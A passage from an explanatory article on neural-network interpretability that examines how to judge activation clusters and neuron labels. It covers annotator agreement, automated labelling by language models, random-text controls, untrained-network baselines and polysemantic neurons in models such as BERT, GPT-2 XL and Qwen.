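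Annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words drawn larger. They could read the sentences the words came from and look up unfamiliar words on Google. They were first asked whether the cluster was meaningful, and could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge". Under the instructions, a cluster was meaningful if its words were alike in meaning, grammar or form, so a cluster of words beginning with "anti" would qualify. Annotators who answered "yes" also had to name the cluster, using a label from a growing shared list or a new one.

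After consolidation, 243 clusters (87.1 percent) counted as meaningful and 36 (12.9 percent) did not. The sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so annotators would probably have rejected between 100 and 160 of the full 1,000 clusters.

The 36 clusters may include both groups of words that an annotator could not understand at all and groups that represented nothing meaningful. The instructions recommended "can't judge" for the first kind and "no" for the second, but 243 and 36 add up to 279, so consolidation left no cluster in the "can't judge" category. A cluster of obscure technical terms and a cluster with nothing in common could both be among the 36.

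Some of the 243 might also fail a stricter test. Annotators did not see words from outside the cluster, so they did not have to check whether a label fit those words too. Some of their labels, such as "noun", "verb" and "named entity", each fit a large share of the words in news text. However, annotators could give a cluster several labels, and a combination can be much narrower, as with one cluster of capitalised German surnames.

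A word cloud also does not show where in a sentence each word appeared. An automatic check found that 35 of the 1,000 clusters consisted almost entirely of words that begin a sentence. An annotator could find that pattern only by reading the sentences.

### What a kappa of 0.61 means

Judges who nearly always say "yes" will agree often even if they answer at random. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

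κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between judges. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the BERT study, the observed agreement averaged 0.917. Suppose two judges each say "yes" at random to 87.9 percent of clusters, a rate that fits the published figures. Both say "yes" with probability 0.879² and both say "no" with probability 0.121², so they agree by chance on 78.7 percent of clusters. Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.787)/(1 − 0.787) = 0.61.

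Dalvi and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.61 as substantial agreement, following a common scale on which "substantial" begins at 0.61. For their second question, whether a cluster could merge with its sibling, agreement was lower, at 82 percent, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64, because the answers were more evenly split and chance agreement was therefore lower.

The 0.61 measures how well each annotator agreed with the consolidated label, which came from the annotators' answers, not how well they agreed with one another. The three annotators disagreed with that label on 8.5, 7.9 and 8.5 percent of clusters, about 70 disagreements in total. If everyone answered "yes" or "no" to every cluster and consolidation never overruled a unanimous answer, then between 35 and 70 of the 279 clusters had a split vote, because each split vote produces one or two disagreements with the label.

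There were at least about as many split votes as the 36 clusters that the study finally rejected. If the true number of split votes was near 70, as a simple majority rule would imply, kappa between the annotators would be only about 0.2. A second panel might well reject a similar number of clusters, but probably not the same 36. One judge's verdict that a cluster has no pattern is therefore weak evidence.

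### Clusters that match no known category

A cluster can have a pattern without matching any known category. Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with ready-made categories and counted a match when at least 90 percent of a cluster's words belonged to the category. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, but only 30 percent. Letter case matched 23 percent, a set of semantic tags 10 percent, and the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, 4 percent. Merging the parts of speech into nine broader classes raised their matches to 50 percent.

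A researcher who relied only on fine-grained parts of speech would report that 70 percent of the clusters had no pattern, more than five times the share that people rejected. One unmatched cluster contains verbs in several forms, so it fits no single verb category, and another contains compound words. People could describe both easily. The study also shows an unmatched cluster that its authors could not interpret.

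A cluster can also match a category that doesn't capture what distinguishes it. The two clusters of decimals, one for percentages and one for money, both match the category "cardinal number".

### Counts from newer models

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the same approach to models trained on source code. Senior computer science students first labelled 500 clusters by hand, using lists of tokens and example code. This was slow, so the researchers switched to language models for labelling. They condensed 1,724 raw labels into 43 standard tags, including "Unclear Behavioral Role". In their main model, CodeBERT, 21 clusters received that tag. If the count refers to all 350 of the model's final-layer clusters, the rate is 6 percent.

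That is less than half the BERT rate, but the two figures are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues discarded clusters with more than 15,000 tokens because these obscured finer structure. Very large clusters are the most likely to be catch-alls, so discarding them probably lowered the count. Code is also easier to categorise than news text because programming languages have strict grammars. At the same 90 percent threshold, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category.

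Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (*From Directions to Regions*, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes activations as many overlapping bell-shaped regions. Judges read 25 texts typical of a region and decided whether its theme was narrow, broad or absent. Both the human annotators and GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model that did most of the labelling, rarely judged that a region had no pattern. The researchers left these cases out of their results and published no count, so the rate could be 1 percent or 5 percent.

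| Model | Clusters or regions | Judge | Answer available for "no pattern" | Share with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 279 | people | "no" or "can't judge" | 12.9% |
| CodeBERT | probably 350 | language model with a fixed set of tags | "Unclear Behavioral Role" | 21 clusters, probably 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B | several hundred | language model, checked against people | "no theme" | rare, no count |

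Two features of the Llama and Gemma study would lower the rate regardless of what the regions contained. The 25 texts came from the part of each region where the fitted density was high, so the judges saw mostly typical members. The instructions also allowed judges to accept a theme if it appeared in a majority of the texts, meaning at least 13 of the 25.

A random set of texts will sometimes appear to have a theme, because a judge considers many properties and one of them may hold for a majority of the texts by chance. Suppose a property such as "mentions a person" holds for 30 percent of all texts. The probability that at least 13 of 25 random texts have it is about 1.7 percent. With 100 independent properties that are each this common, the probability that at least one holds for a majority of the texts is about 83 percent. Real properties overlap and most are rarer, so the true figure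 is probably lower.

Agreement between judges also depends on the question. Three annotators and GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 regions was narrow or broad. That question is often easy, because the instructions told annotators to call a region narrow if its texts shared the same token. In a harder task, annotators looked at the texts at the extremes of a direction in which activations vary within a region, and decided whether those texts shared a pattern of meaning, a pattern of form or neither. Across 58 directions, average kappa was only 0.29 between pairs of people and 0.44 between the model and the people.

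### Why a labelling model names almost everything

Large models have too many clusters for people to read, so researchers label them automatically. They pick some members of a cluster, usually the most typical or most strongly activating, and mark the relevant token in each text. They then ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common, and its answer becomes the cluster's label.

Prompts for labelling clusters are often written as if every cluster has a pattern. The PRISM method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* sorts each neuron's texts into five clusters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, labels them. Its instructions are to describe the common pattern in the texts without using quotations, full sentences or lists of the highlighted words. The prompt has no option for answering that the texts have no pattern.

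Shafran and colleagues used a separate prompt to generate descriptions of their regions. It requires the labelling model to give the most concise summary of whatever pattern it can infer, even if the examples are uninformative. The last line of the response must contain a single interpretation.

Even a careful labeller can usually find a description that is true of a cluster's members, such as "words from news reports" for the invented harbour cluster. Because the labeller sees only members, it can't tell from its input whether the description also fits non-members.

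Some PRISM labels for GPT-2 XL seem to result from this. One description lists customer service, religious texts, television series, golf rules, summer camps and international relations. The labeller has written out the cluster's contents in a form that resembles a label. A person would probably conclude that the cluster is ambiguous, but a program that counts labelled clusters would count it as a success.

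Labels can also be specific and wrong. When Sharma and colleagues left the surrounding code out of their first prompts, GPT-4o labelled the symbol "<" as an opening bracket in a cluster where it marked a constraint on a data type. After they added context and worked examples, a single expert judged 95.8 percent of the labels acceptable. This is an easier test than whether a label would exclude other clusters.

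People given the same task as the labelling model behave similarly. One of the PRISM researchers labelled the clusters of six neurons without seeing the model's descriptions. For one neuron with several meanings, the person and the model each produced a full set of labels. Both found special occasions and US presidents, but the person's other labels included "separation" and "encryption", while the model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences".

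### Controls with random sentences and shuffled descriptions

A control shows what the labelling procedure produces when there is no pattern to find. The PRISM researchers ran two controls on GPT-2 XL, using 60 neurons from three layers.

To score each description, the researchers first had Gemini write ten new texts featuring the described concept. They ran these texts and 1,000 random reference texts through GPT-2 XL and averaged the neuron's activation over each text. The score, called AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen reference text, so a useless description scores about 0.5. If two concept texts have activations of 3 and 1 and two reference texts have 2 and 0, the concept text has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

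In the first control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating texts with random sentences, shuffled them into clusters and had Gemini label the clusters as usual. They expected Gemini to find no coherent shared description, but it wrote descriptions that they could score. In the second control, they kept the real descriptions but assigned them to the wrong neurons.

Each neuron has five descriptions, so the study reports the best and the average of their five scores. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

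| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| From real clusters | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| From random sentences | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |
| Shuffled between neurons | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) |

Real clusters scored higher than both controls in both columns, and the intervals do not overlap, so the real descriptions carry information about the neurons. The scores should be compared with the controls rather than with the usual chance level of 0.5, because random sentences reached an AUC of 0.68.

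Taking the best of five raises the chance level because it picks out lucky scores. Even a description unrelated to the neuron will sometimes score above 0.5, since the ten texts written for it may happen to activate the neuron. For ten independent texts compared with 1,000 reference texts, the standard deviation of a useless description's AUC is

√((10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.092

Useless descriptions would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.092 from sampling noise. The largest of five independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.5 + 1.16 × 0.092, or 0.61.

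The controls scored somewhat higher, at 0.65 and 0.68. Ten texts on one topic are not independent, since a neuron that reacts to one may react to most of them, so the scores vary more. The gap between the two columns implies a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12 for the control descriptions. Luck does not systematically raise the average of five, so it stays close to 0.5 in both controls.

The same effect complicates comparisons between methods. On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's descriptions scored 0.65 on average, about the same as the 0.64 for an older method that writes one description per neuron. PRISM's best of five scored 0.85. PRISM may still have an advantage, because a neuron with several meanings needs several descriptions and some may be better than others. Comparing the older method with PRISM's best of five would be fairer if the older method also generated five descriptions per neuron.

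These scores are too noisy to show whether a particular cluster is ambiguous. Descriptions of real clusters scored 0.65 on average, only about one standard deviation above the average for random sentences, so many of them must fall within the range that random sentences produce. Researchers can use the controls to show that a set of clusters has patterns overall, but they need many more than ten texts per description to judge a single cluster.

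The average PRISM description scored 0.52 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same as the shuffled descriptions on GPT-2 XL. The researchers did not run the two controls on Llama, so this comparison is between different models. Still, it suggests that although every cluster had a label, a typical label for a Llama neuron gave little information about what activates that neuron.

### Telling clusters from decoys

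In another kind of test, a judge tries to tell real clusters from decoys without using a label. This comes closer to the definition of an ambiguous cluster, because the judge has to separate members from non-members, and a description that fits everything doesn't help.

The analysis that divided a million Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct activations into 2,048 clusters included a test of this kind. Over 500 trials, a language model was correct about 97 percent of the time for clusters and 79 percent for SAE features. This is good evidence that most of the clusters have a recognisable pattern at their centre.

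The test is less useful for finding ambiguous clusters. It had 500 trials for 2,048 clusters, so most clusters were never tested. A single trial also cannot show that a cluster is ambiguous. About 15 trials failed, and each failure could be due to an ambiguous cluster or a mistake by the judge. The judge can also pass a trial on an ambiguous cluster by guessing.

The comparison with SAE features is weaker still, because the analysis sampled clusters and features to different depths. When a test uses only the most typical examples, a larger sample makes the same cluster's examples look more alike. For example, k-means split the standard bell curve into two clusters with centroids near plus and minus 0.80. In a sample of 1,000 activations, the 20 nearest to the right-hand centroid lie between about 0.77 and 0.83. In a sample of 10,000, the nearest 20 span a range about ten times narrower. Some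 of the 18-point gap between clusters and SAE features could therefore come from the difference in sampling depth.

The bell curve also shows why a test on the 20 members nearest the centroid reveals little about a cluster's edge. A judge who compares values near 0.80 with values near −0.80 sees two different groups and scores perfectly, although nobody could distinguish activations just either side of the boundary at 0. An arbitrary division of a continuous cloud can pass this test as easily as a real one.

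If the million Qwen activations were spread evenly over 2,048 clusters, each cluster would have about 490 members, and the 20 nearest the centroid would make up 4 percent of it. The other 96 percent might share the pattern, share it weakly or fit a neighbouring cluster better. Sampling members at several distances from the centroid would help tell these cases apart. Drawing the decoys from the nearest other cluster would also help, because a vague pattern is most likely to fail there.

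### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Even a clear, well-tested pattern may not come from anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on activations from trained language models and from versions of the same models with random weights. They used open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

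There were three random versions of each model. In the first, random noise with the same average size and spread as the trained weights replaced every weight. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. The third was the model before training. The control was the trained model with fresh random noise for each token in place of its usual input, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs.

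Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to decide which markings were correct, a test called fuzzing. The result is again an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the scores partly separated them. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

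A random network can earn high scores because it applies the same random transformation to every input. Every occurrence of "Monday" starts as the same vector and passes through the same weights, so the resulting activations are similar even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "Monday", and a labeller can describe it correctly. K-means would probably find a similar cluster.

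Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores missed by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as features came to depend less on single tokens, but tended to stay low in the random models. They present entropy as a rough indicator of how abstract a feature is, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest.

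These scores fell to near chance in the noise control, where no token had a consistent representation, so they do respond to a lack of pattern. But a high score is not evidence that training produced the pattern, and a low score is hard to interpret in the later layers of a trained model. A feature or cluster there may depend on something abstract that the labeller cannot describe, and so score lower than a single-token feature from an untrained network.

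## Mixed clusters and neurons with several meanings

The texts that activate a polysemantic neuron may show no common pattern until they are grouped by subject. Clustering can do this, but the result depends on whether the algorithm compares the texts themselves or what in them made the neuron fire.

### How PRISM sorts one neuron's texts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* describes a method that compares how the texts read. It has five steps for each neuron.

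1. Run English web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Keep the top one percent of excerpts, divide them by rank into 1,000 narrow bands, and take one excerpt from each band.
2. Turn the 1,000 excerpts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model.
3. Divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation and ask for a short label. Square brackets mark the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly, up to a tenth of each excerpt.
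5. Turn the five labels into vectors, calculate the cosine similarity of each of the ten pairs, and average the results. A low average suggests a polysemantic neuron, and a high one suggests a neuron with a single meaning.

The researchers sampled from across the top percent, instead of taking the 1,000 strongest excerpts, to cover a wider range of subjects. A neuron with one meaning also gets five clusters, but their labels should be similar and the score should be high.

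In 2023, a labelling project at OpenAI marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it might respond to only one thing. PRISM's labels for the neuron include quantities (numbers and time periods), personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These labels have little in common, so the neuron counts as highly polysemantic.

That reading is plausible, but a neuron that responds to only one thing could produce similar labels. The embedding model compares whole excerpts, each several hundred words long, while the neuron may respond to only a few words in them. If a neuron fired on "a" and "an", its excerpts would cover many subjects, and k-means would group them by subject. The label "personal experiences or opinions" describes a subject, and almost all English passages on that subject would contain the "indefinite articles before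 nouns" named in another label. Two of the labels may also describe the same pattern, since "a week" and "three weeks" both state how many.

Averaging over the excerpt also favours texts in which the neuron fires weakly throughout. An excerpt with an activation of 50 on one token and 0 on the other 511 averages about 0.1, so it ranks below an excerpt with an activation of 0.5 on every token. If a neuron responds sharply to one rare word, PRISM may therefore miss the texts that best show what it responds to.

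The similarity score does not show whether a neuron has one stray meaning or several related ones. Suppose four of a neuron's five labels have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Six pairs score 0.8 and four score 0.1, so the average is 0.52. Five labels for different kinds of kitchen tool could have the same average if every pair scored 0.52.

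### What an unclear cluster can show

Several clear clusters on unrelated subjects are evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The evidence is stronger if descriptions of the clusters predict the neuron's activations better than descriptions of random sentences do, as PRISM's did on average for GPT-2 XL. One unclear cluster is not evidence of polysemanticity, because it has at least three possible causes.

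An ambiguous cluster may contain two meanings that k-means merged. If a neuron has seven meanings and k-means sorts its texts into five clusters, at least two meanings must share a cluster. A researcher can check by running k-means again on only the ambiguous cluster's texts. If two nameable groups appear, the cluster was mixed and the neuron has at least one more meaning than the first run showed.

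An ambiguous cluster may contain several rare meanings. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 small whose texts for one common behaviour outnumbered those for a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, about 20 of 1,000 excerpts would show the rarer meaning.

K-means will often fail to separate so small a group. Suppose the other 980 excerpts form a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1 along its widest direction, and k-means is limited to two clusters. Cutting the cloud in half removes about 64 percent of the variance in that direction, which lowers the total squared distance by 0.637 × 980, or about 624. Separating the 20 rare excerpts lowers it by (980 × 20 / 1,000) × d², or 19.6d², where d is the distance between the centres of the two groups. K-means therefore isolates the rare meaning only if d is more than about 5.6 standard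 deviations of the cloud. Using five clusters makes this easier, but a cloud with hundreds of dimensions can also be cut in many other directions. If a neuron has ten rare meanings, they could all be scattered among its named clusters or gathered in one cluster that nobody can name.

The third possible cause is weak activation. A neuron may fire only weakly on many of the excerpts in its top one percent. If it fires strongly on one excerpt in 1,000, strong excerpts make up a tenth of the top one percent, and about 900 of PRISM's 1,000 excerpts activate it more weakly. Cammarata reports that weak activations usually broaden a neuron's subject without changing it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Excerpts with even weaker activations might have nothing recognisable in common.

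Weak activations may not matter much to the model either. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model in which each token passes through only some of the neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations for every piece of text, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A researcher with an unclear cluster should therefore compare its members' activations with the neuron's strongest ones. If they are all weak, the cluster is poor evidence of what the neuron mainly does.

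A polysemantic neuron with large activations can also mix up clusters of whole activation vectors. Suppose neuron 1 responds strongly to ships' names and to percentages, and three tokens have these vectors:

- (10, 1, 0) for one ship's name
- (10, 0, 1) for a percentage
- (2, 1, 0) for another ship's name

The squared distance between the first ship and the percentage is 2, but the squared distance between the two ships is 64. Most clustering methods would therefore group the first ship with the percentage. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before clustering reduces the problem.

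### Related and unrelated meanings

A neuron is faceted if it fires for several kinds of text that one description covers, such as knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. A neuron that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic, because any description covering both would also cover a lot of text that doesn't activate the neuron. Both kinds of neuron can produce equally tidy clusters, so the number of clusters doesn't distinguish them.

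When an algorithm merges groups with related meanings, such as knives, forks and spoons, the cluster is still easy to name unless the judge misses the broader term "cutlery". A cluster that merges unrelated groups, such as dice and poetry, is ambiguous.

Foote found that neurons with several related behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 small. One neuron in the seventh of its twelve layers had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote's algorithm records the order in which clusters merge, and these two were close together in that order. The order can be used to check for facets, because related groups should merge early, while unrelated ones, such as dice and poetry, should stay separate until almost everything has merged.

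Some neurons fall between the two types. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each pattern has an obvious link to the one before, but "do it yourself" has no obvious link to "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. A judge would probably find a cluster ambiguous if it contained texts from both ends of such a chain but none from the middle.

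Cammarata has also reinterpreted a famous example of unrelated meanings, a neuron in an image model that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now regards it as a detector of pointed objects. This label is broad, but it can be tested because it implies that the neuron should not fire for some things. The neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

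### Grouping texts by what drives the neuron

Whether two texts read alike does not reliably show whether they activate a neuron for the same reason. Foote therefore compares only the part of the input that the neuron uses. Foote multiplies the inputs by the neuron's weights, as the neuron does, but keeps the list of products instead of adding them up. Foote calls this list a neuron embedding.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use the same calculation and call the result a contribution vector:

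c = W ⊙ q

Here q is the list of activations in the preceding layer, W is the neuron's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. Each entry of c is the amount that one unit in that layer added to the neuron's total input.

Suppose a neuron has three upstream units and weights W = (2, 3, 0). The first unit responds to dice, the second to poetic language, and the third to text set in short lines. Line length does not affect the neuron because the third weight is zero.

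| Text | q | c = W ⊙ q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rules in short lines | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Dice rules in a paragraph | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Poem in short lines | (0, 2, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |
| Prose poem about dice | (1.5, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | 6 |

The neuron has the same total for all four texts, so its activation alone cannot separate them. In the preceding layer's activations, q, the cosine similarity is 0.80 between the dice rules in short lines and the poem in short lines, but only 0.51 between the two sets of dice rules. An algorithm that compared q would therefore group texts by layout, which has no effect on this neuron. The contribution vectors have a similarity of 1 for the two sets of dice rules and 0 for the dice rules and the poem.

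Foote tested the idea on GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, the method collected up to 100 examples with at least 75 percent of the neuron's highest known activation. It then clustered them from the bottom up until no two clusters were closer than 0.5, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Unlike PRISM, this does not fix the number of clusters. The typical distance within clusters was 0.21 with neuron embeddings and 0.31 with the unmultiplied lists, and the distance between clusters was 0.73 compared with 0.63. The multiplication changes the space in which both distances are measured, so the tighter clusters are not necessarily more meaningful. Foote also reports that the groupings contained fewer errors, but this evidence is anecdotal.

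To split a neuron, DUNE collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, calculates their contribution vectors and rescales each one to length 1, so that only the relative contributions of upstream units matter. It then clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, which can leave ambiguous points unassigned.

The prose poem's contribution vector has a similarity of 0.71 to both the dice rules and the poems. K-means would have to put the text in one of the two groups. If there are many dice texts and many poems but few texts like this one, HDBSCAN leaves it out, and the two clusters stay clean.

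DUNE next replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster. In simplified form, it gives each upstream weight to the cluster that clearly depends on it most, or shares the weight equally if no cluster does. The dice subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0) and the poetry subunit gets (0, 3, 0). For the prose poem, each subunit produces 3, which adds up to the original total of 6. HDBSCAN left this text out of both clusters, but its activation comes equally from the two known meanings, not from a third.

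The subunits always add up to the original total, so the split does not change the model's behaviour. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the images that most activated DUNE's subunits were much more alike than those that most activated the original units, with a coherence score of about 65 compared with 36. Three AI judges ranked DUNE second for coherence among 12 options, and the original units ninth. Across repeated runs, matched subunits had an average similarity of 92 percent. These main experiments used images, and a judge can see at a glance whether a group of images belongs together.

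The method assumes that different meanings reach a neuron through different upstream units. If one unit in the preceding layer already responds to both dice and poetry, the contribution vectors for the two will be similar and the clusters will stay mixed. The method may also split one meaning into two clusters if that meaning reaches the neuron by two routes, for example when numbers are written as digits and as words.

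In language models, contribution vectors also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. A neuron in the MLP usually reads from the stream of numbers that runs from layer to layer. Unlike neurons, the individual positions in this stream have no special status. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting every weight to match would leave the model's computation the same but change the contribution vectors. Rotating the first two axes of the toy example by 45 degrees turns the neuron's weights for them from (2, 3) into about (−0.71, 3.54). The contributions of the dice rules become (−1.5, 7.5), and those of the poem become (1, 5). Both still add up to 6, but their similarity rises from 0 to 0.92, and a clustering algorithm would put them together.

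Foote's method multiplies numbers from this stream, so its clusters depend partly on axes that may have no meaning. This objection is much weaker for the DINOv2 experiments because DUNE had 3,072 upstream inputs there, the same as the number of neurons in one DINOv2 MLP.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes that a small set of other neurons firing at the same time can identify each of a polysemantic neuron's clusters. In the three-neuron layer, for example, neurons 2 and 3 show whether neuron 1 fired for a ship or a percentage. This is still a hypothesis, but if it holds, researchers could check a mixed cluster by listing which other neurons are active for each of its texts.

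### How far the method sets the number of meanings

PRISM always makes five clusters, so it cannot count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* reports a count, which differs widely between models. The table shows the average number of meanings per neuron, with the layer in brackets.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.05 (5) | 2.48 (5) | 2.29 (5) |
| 5.53 (10) | 2.49 (9) | 2.37 (9) |
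| 4.70 (20) | 2.22 (18) | 2.26 (18) |
| 4.48 (31) | 2.32 (25) | 2.42 (25) |

NeuronScope clusters pieces of a written explanation instead of texts or activations. A language model, told to keep every plausible cue, reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a broad explanation. The method then splits this explanation into single conditions that a test could prove wrong. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, an algorithm clusters them, and NeuronScope counts each cluster as one meaning of the neuron.

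The count therefore depends on how much the first model writes. A model told to keep every plausible cue will mention features of the texts that have nothing to do with the neuron, and each may become a cluster. If the model overlooks a real meaning, that meaning cannot become a cluster. The clustering also separates related facets. The paper's example of two distinct meanings is causation and the use of prepositions, which might be two aspects of one grammatical function.

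Llama has about twice as many meanings per neuron as the other two models, but its explanations predict activations less well at every depth. Their average correlation with the real activations is 0.39 to 0.52, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the other models. Llama's neurons may be more complicated, or the procedure may be dividing them into fragments that fit badly. The results also don't clearly support the paper's description of neurons as increasingly polysemantic in deeper layers, because Llama has fewer meanings per neuron at layer 31 than at layer 5, and the other two models' counts hardly change.

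A useful control would be to run the same procedure on random texts, as PRISM did. If NeuronScope found two meanings in random texts, a count of 2.3 for a real neuron would mean little, though a count of 5 would be harder to dismiss. Until someone runs this control, the figures are more useful for comparing layers of one model than for estimating how many meanings a neuron has.

### How common polysemantic neurons are

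Until recently, most evidence suggested that polysemantic neurons were the norm. Cammarata reports that Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also started the OpenAI project that marked neuron 3815 as possibly monosemantic. By its most generous measure, that project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, found neurons less interpretable than SAE features.

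Several studies from 2026 dispute this picture. Neurons in most recent models multiply two totals together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron with one job at each pole can therefore have two jobs in all. If the poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

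The sign of an activation also matters for clustering. Shone and Dunlap report that the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel does so through its negative activations. PRISM's labels would miss that role because PRISM marks only tokens with positive activations.

The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent exaggerates the change. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and different criteria. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL for both figures. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The criterion still differs from the one used in 2023, but better tools evidently explain much of the improvement.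 No single main meaning was found for the other 30 percent or so of the sample, which would correspond to about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity into "modes" according to the upstream neurons that drive it and the downstream neurons that use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely touches on a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

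The researchers also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their appendix describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Foote found a similar neuron, whose main behaviour outnumbered its second by almost 50 to 1. A method that samples a few dozen strong activations would probably miss both rare behaviours.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features. A circuit here is a set of internal parts that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task, and it is sparse if it needs few of them. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), one of the tasks was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". Even if a few neurons account for most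 of the model's behaviour on one task, they may have other roles, since a polysemantic neuron could belong to one sparse circuit for dice and another for poetry.

Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. For example, a neuron with the vector (0.5, 0, 1) and an activation of 3 adds (1.5, 0, 3). Different texts can change the size or sign of this contribution, but it always lies along the same line.

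The 1 percent figure therefore measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90 percent. A neuron that fires for dice in one text and for poetry in another would count as contributing two concepts at once only if its contribution to a single text carried both. The texts it fires on would still form two unrelated clusters.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is the best-known critic of the new optimism. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Much of the disagreement is about chains like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself". Someone who counts such a chain as one job will find clean neurons nearly everywhere, but many of those neurons count as mixed if all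 the texts must share a property. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

The evidence supports part of the newer view. The estimate that 1.7 percent of neurons are interpretable was far too low, and a neuron's strong activations usually have a describable subject. The claim that nearly all neurons have one meaning has weaker support, because it rests on preliminary audits and a generous definition.

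### What each view predicts for ambiguous clusters

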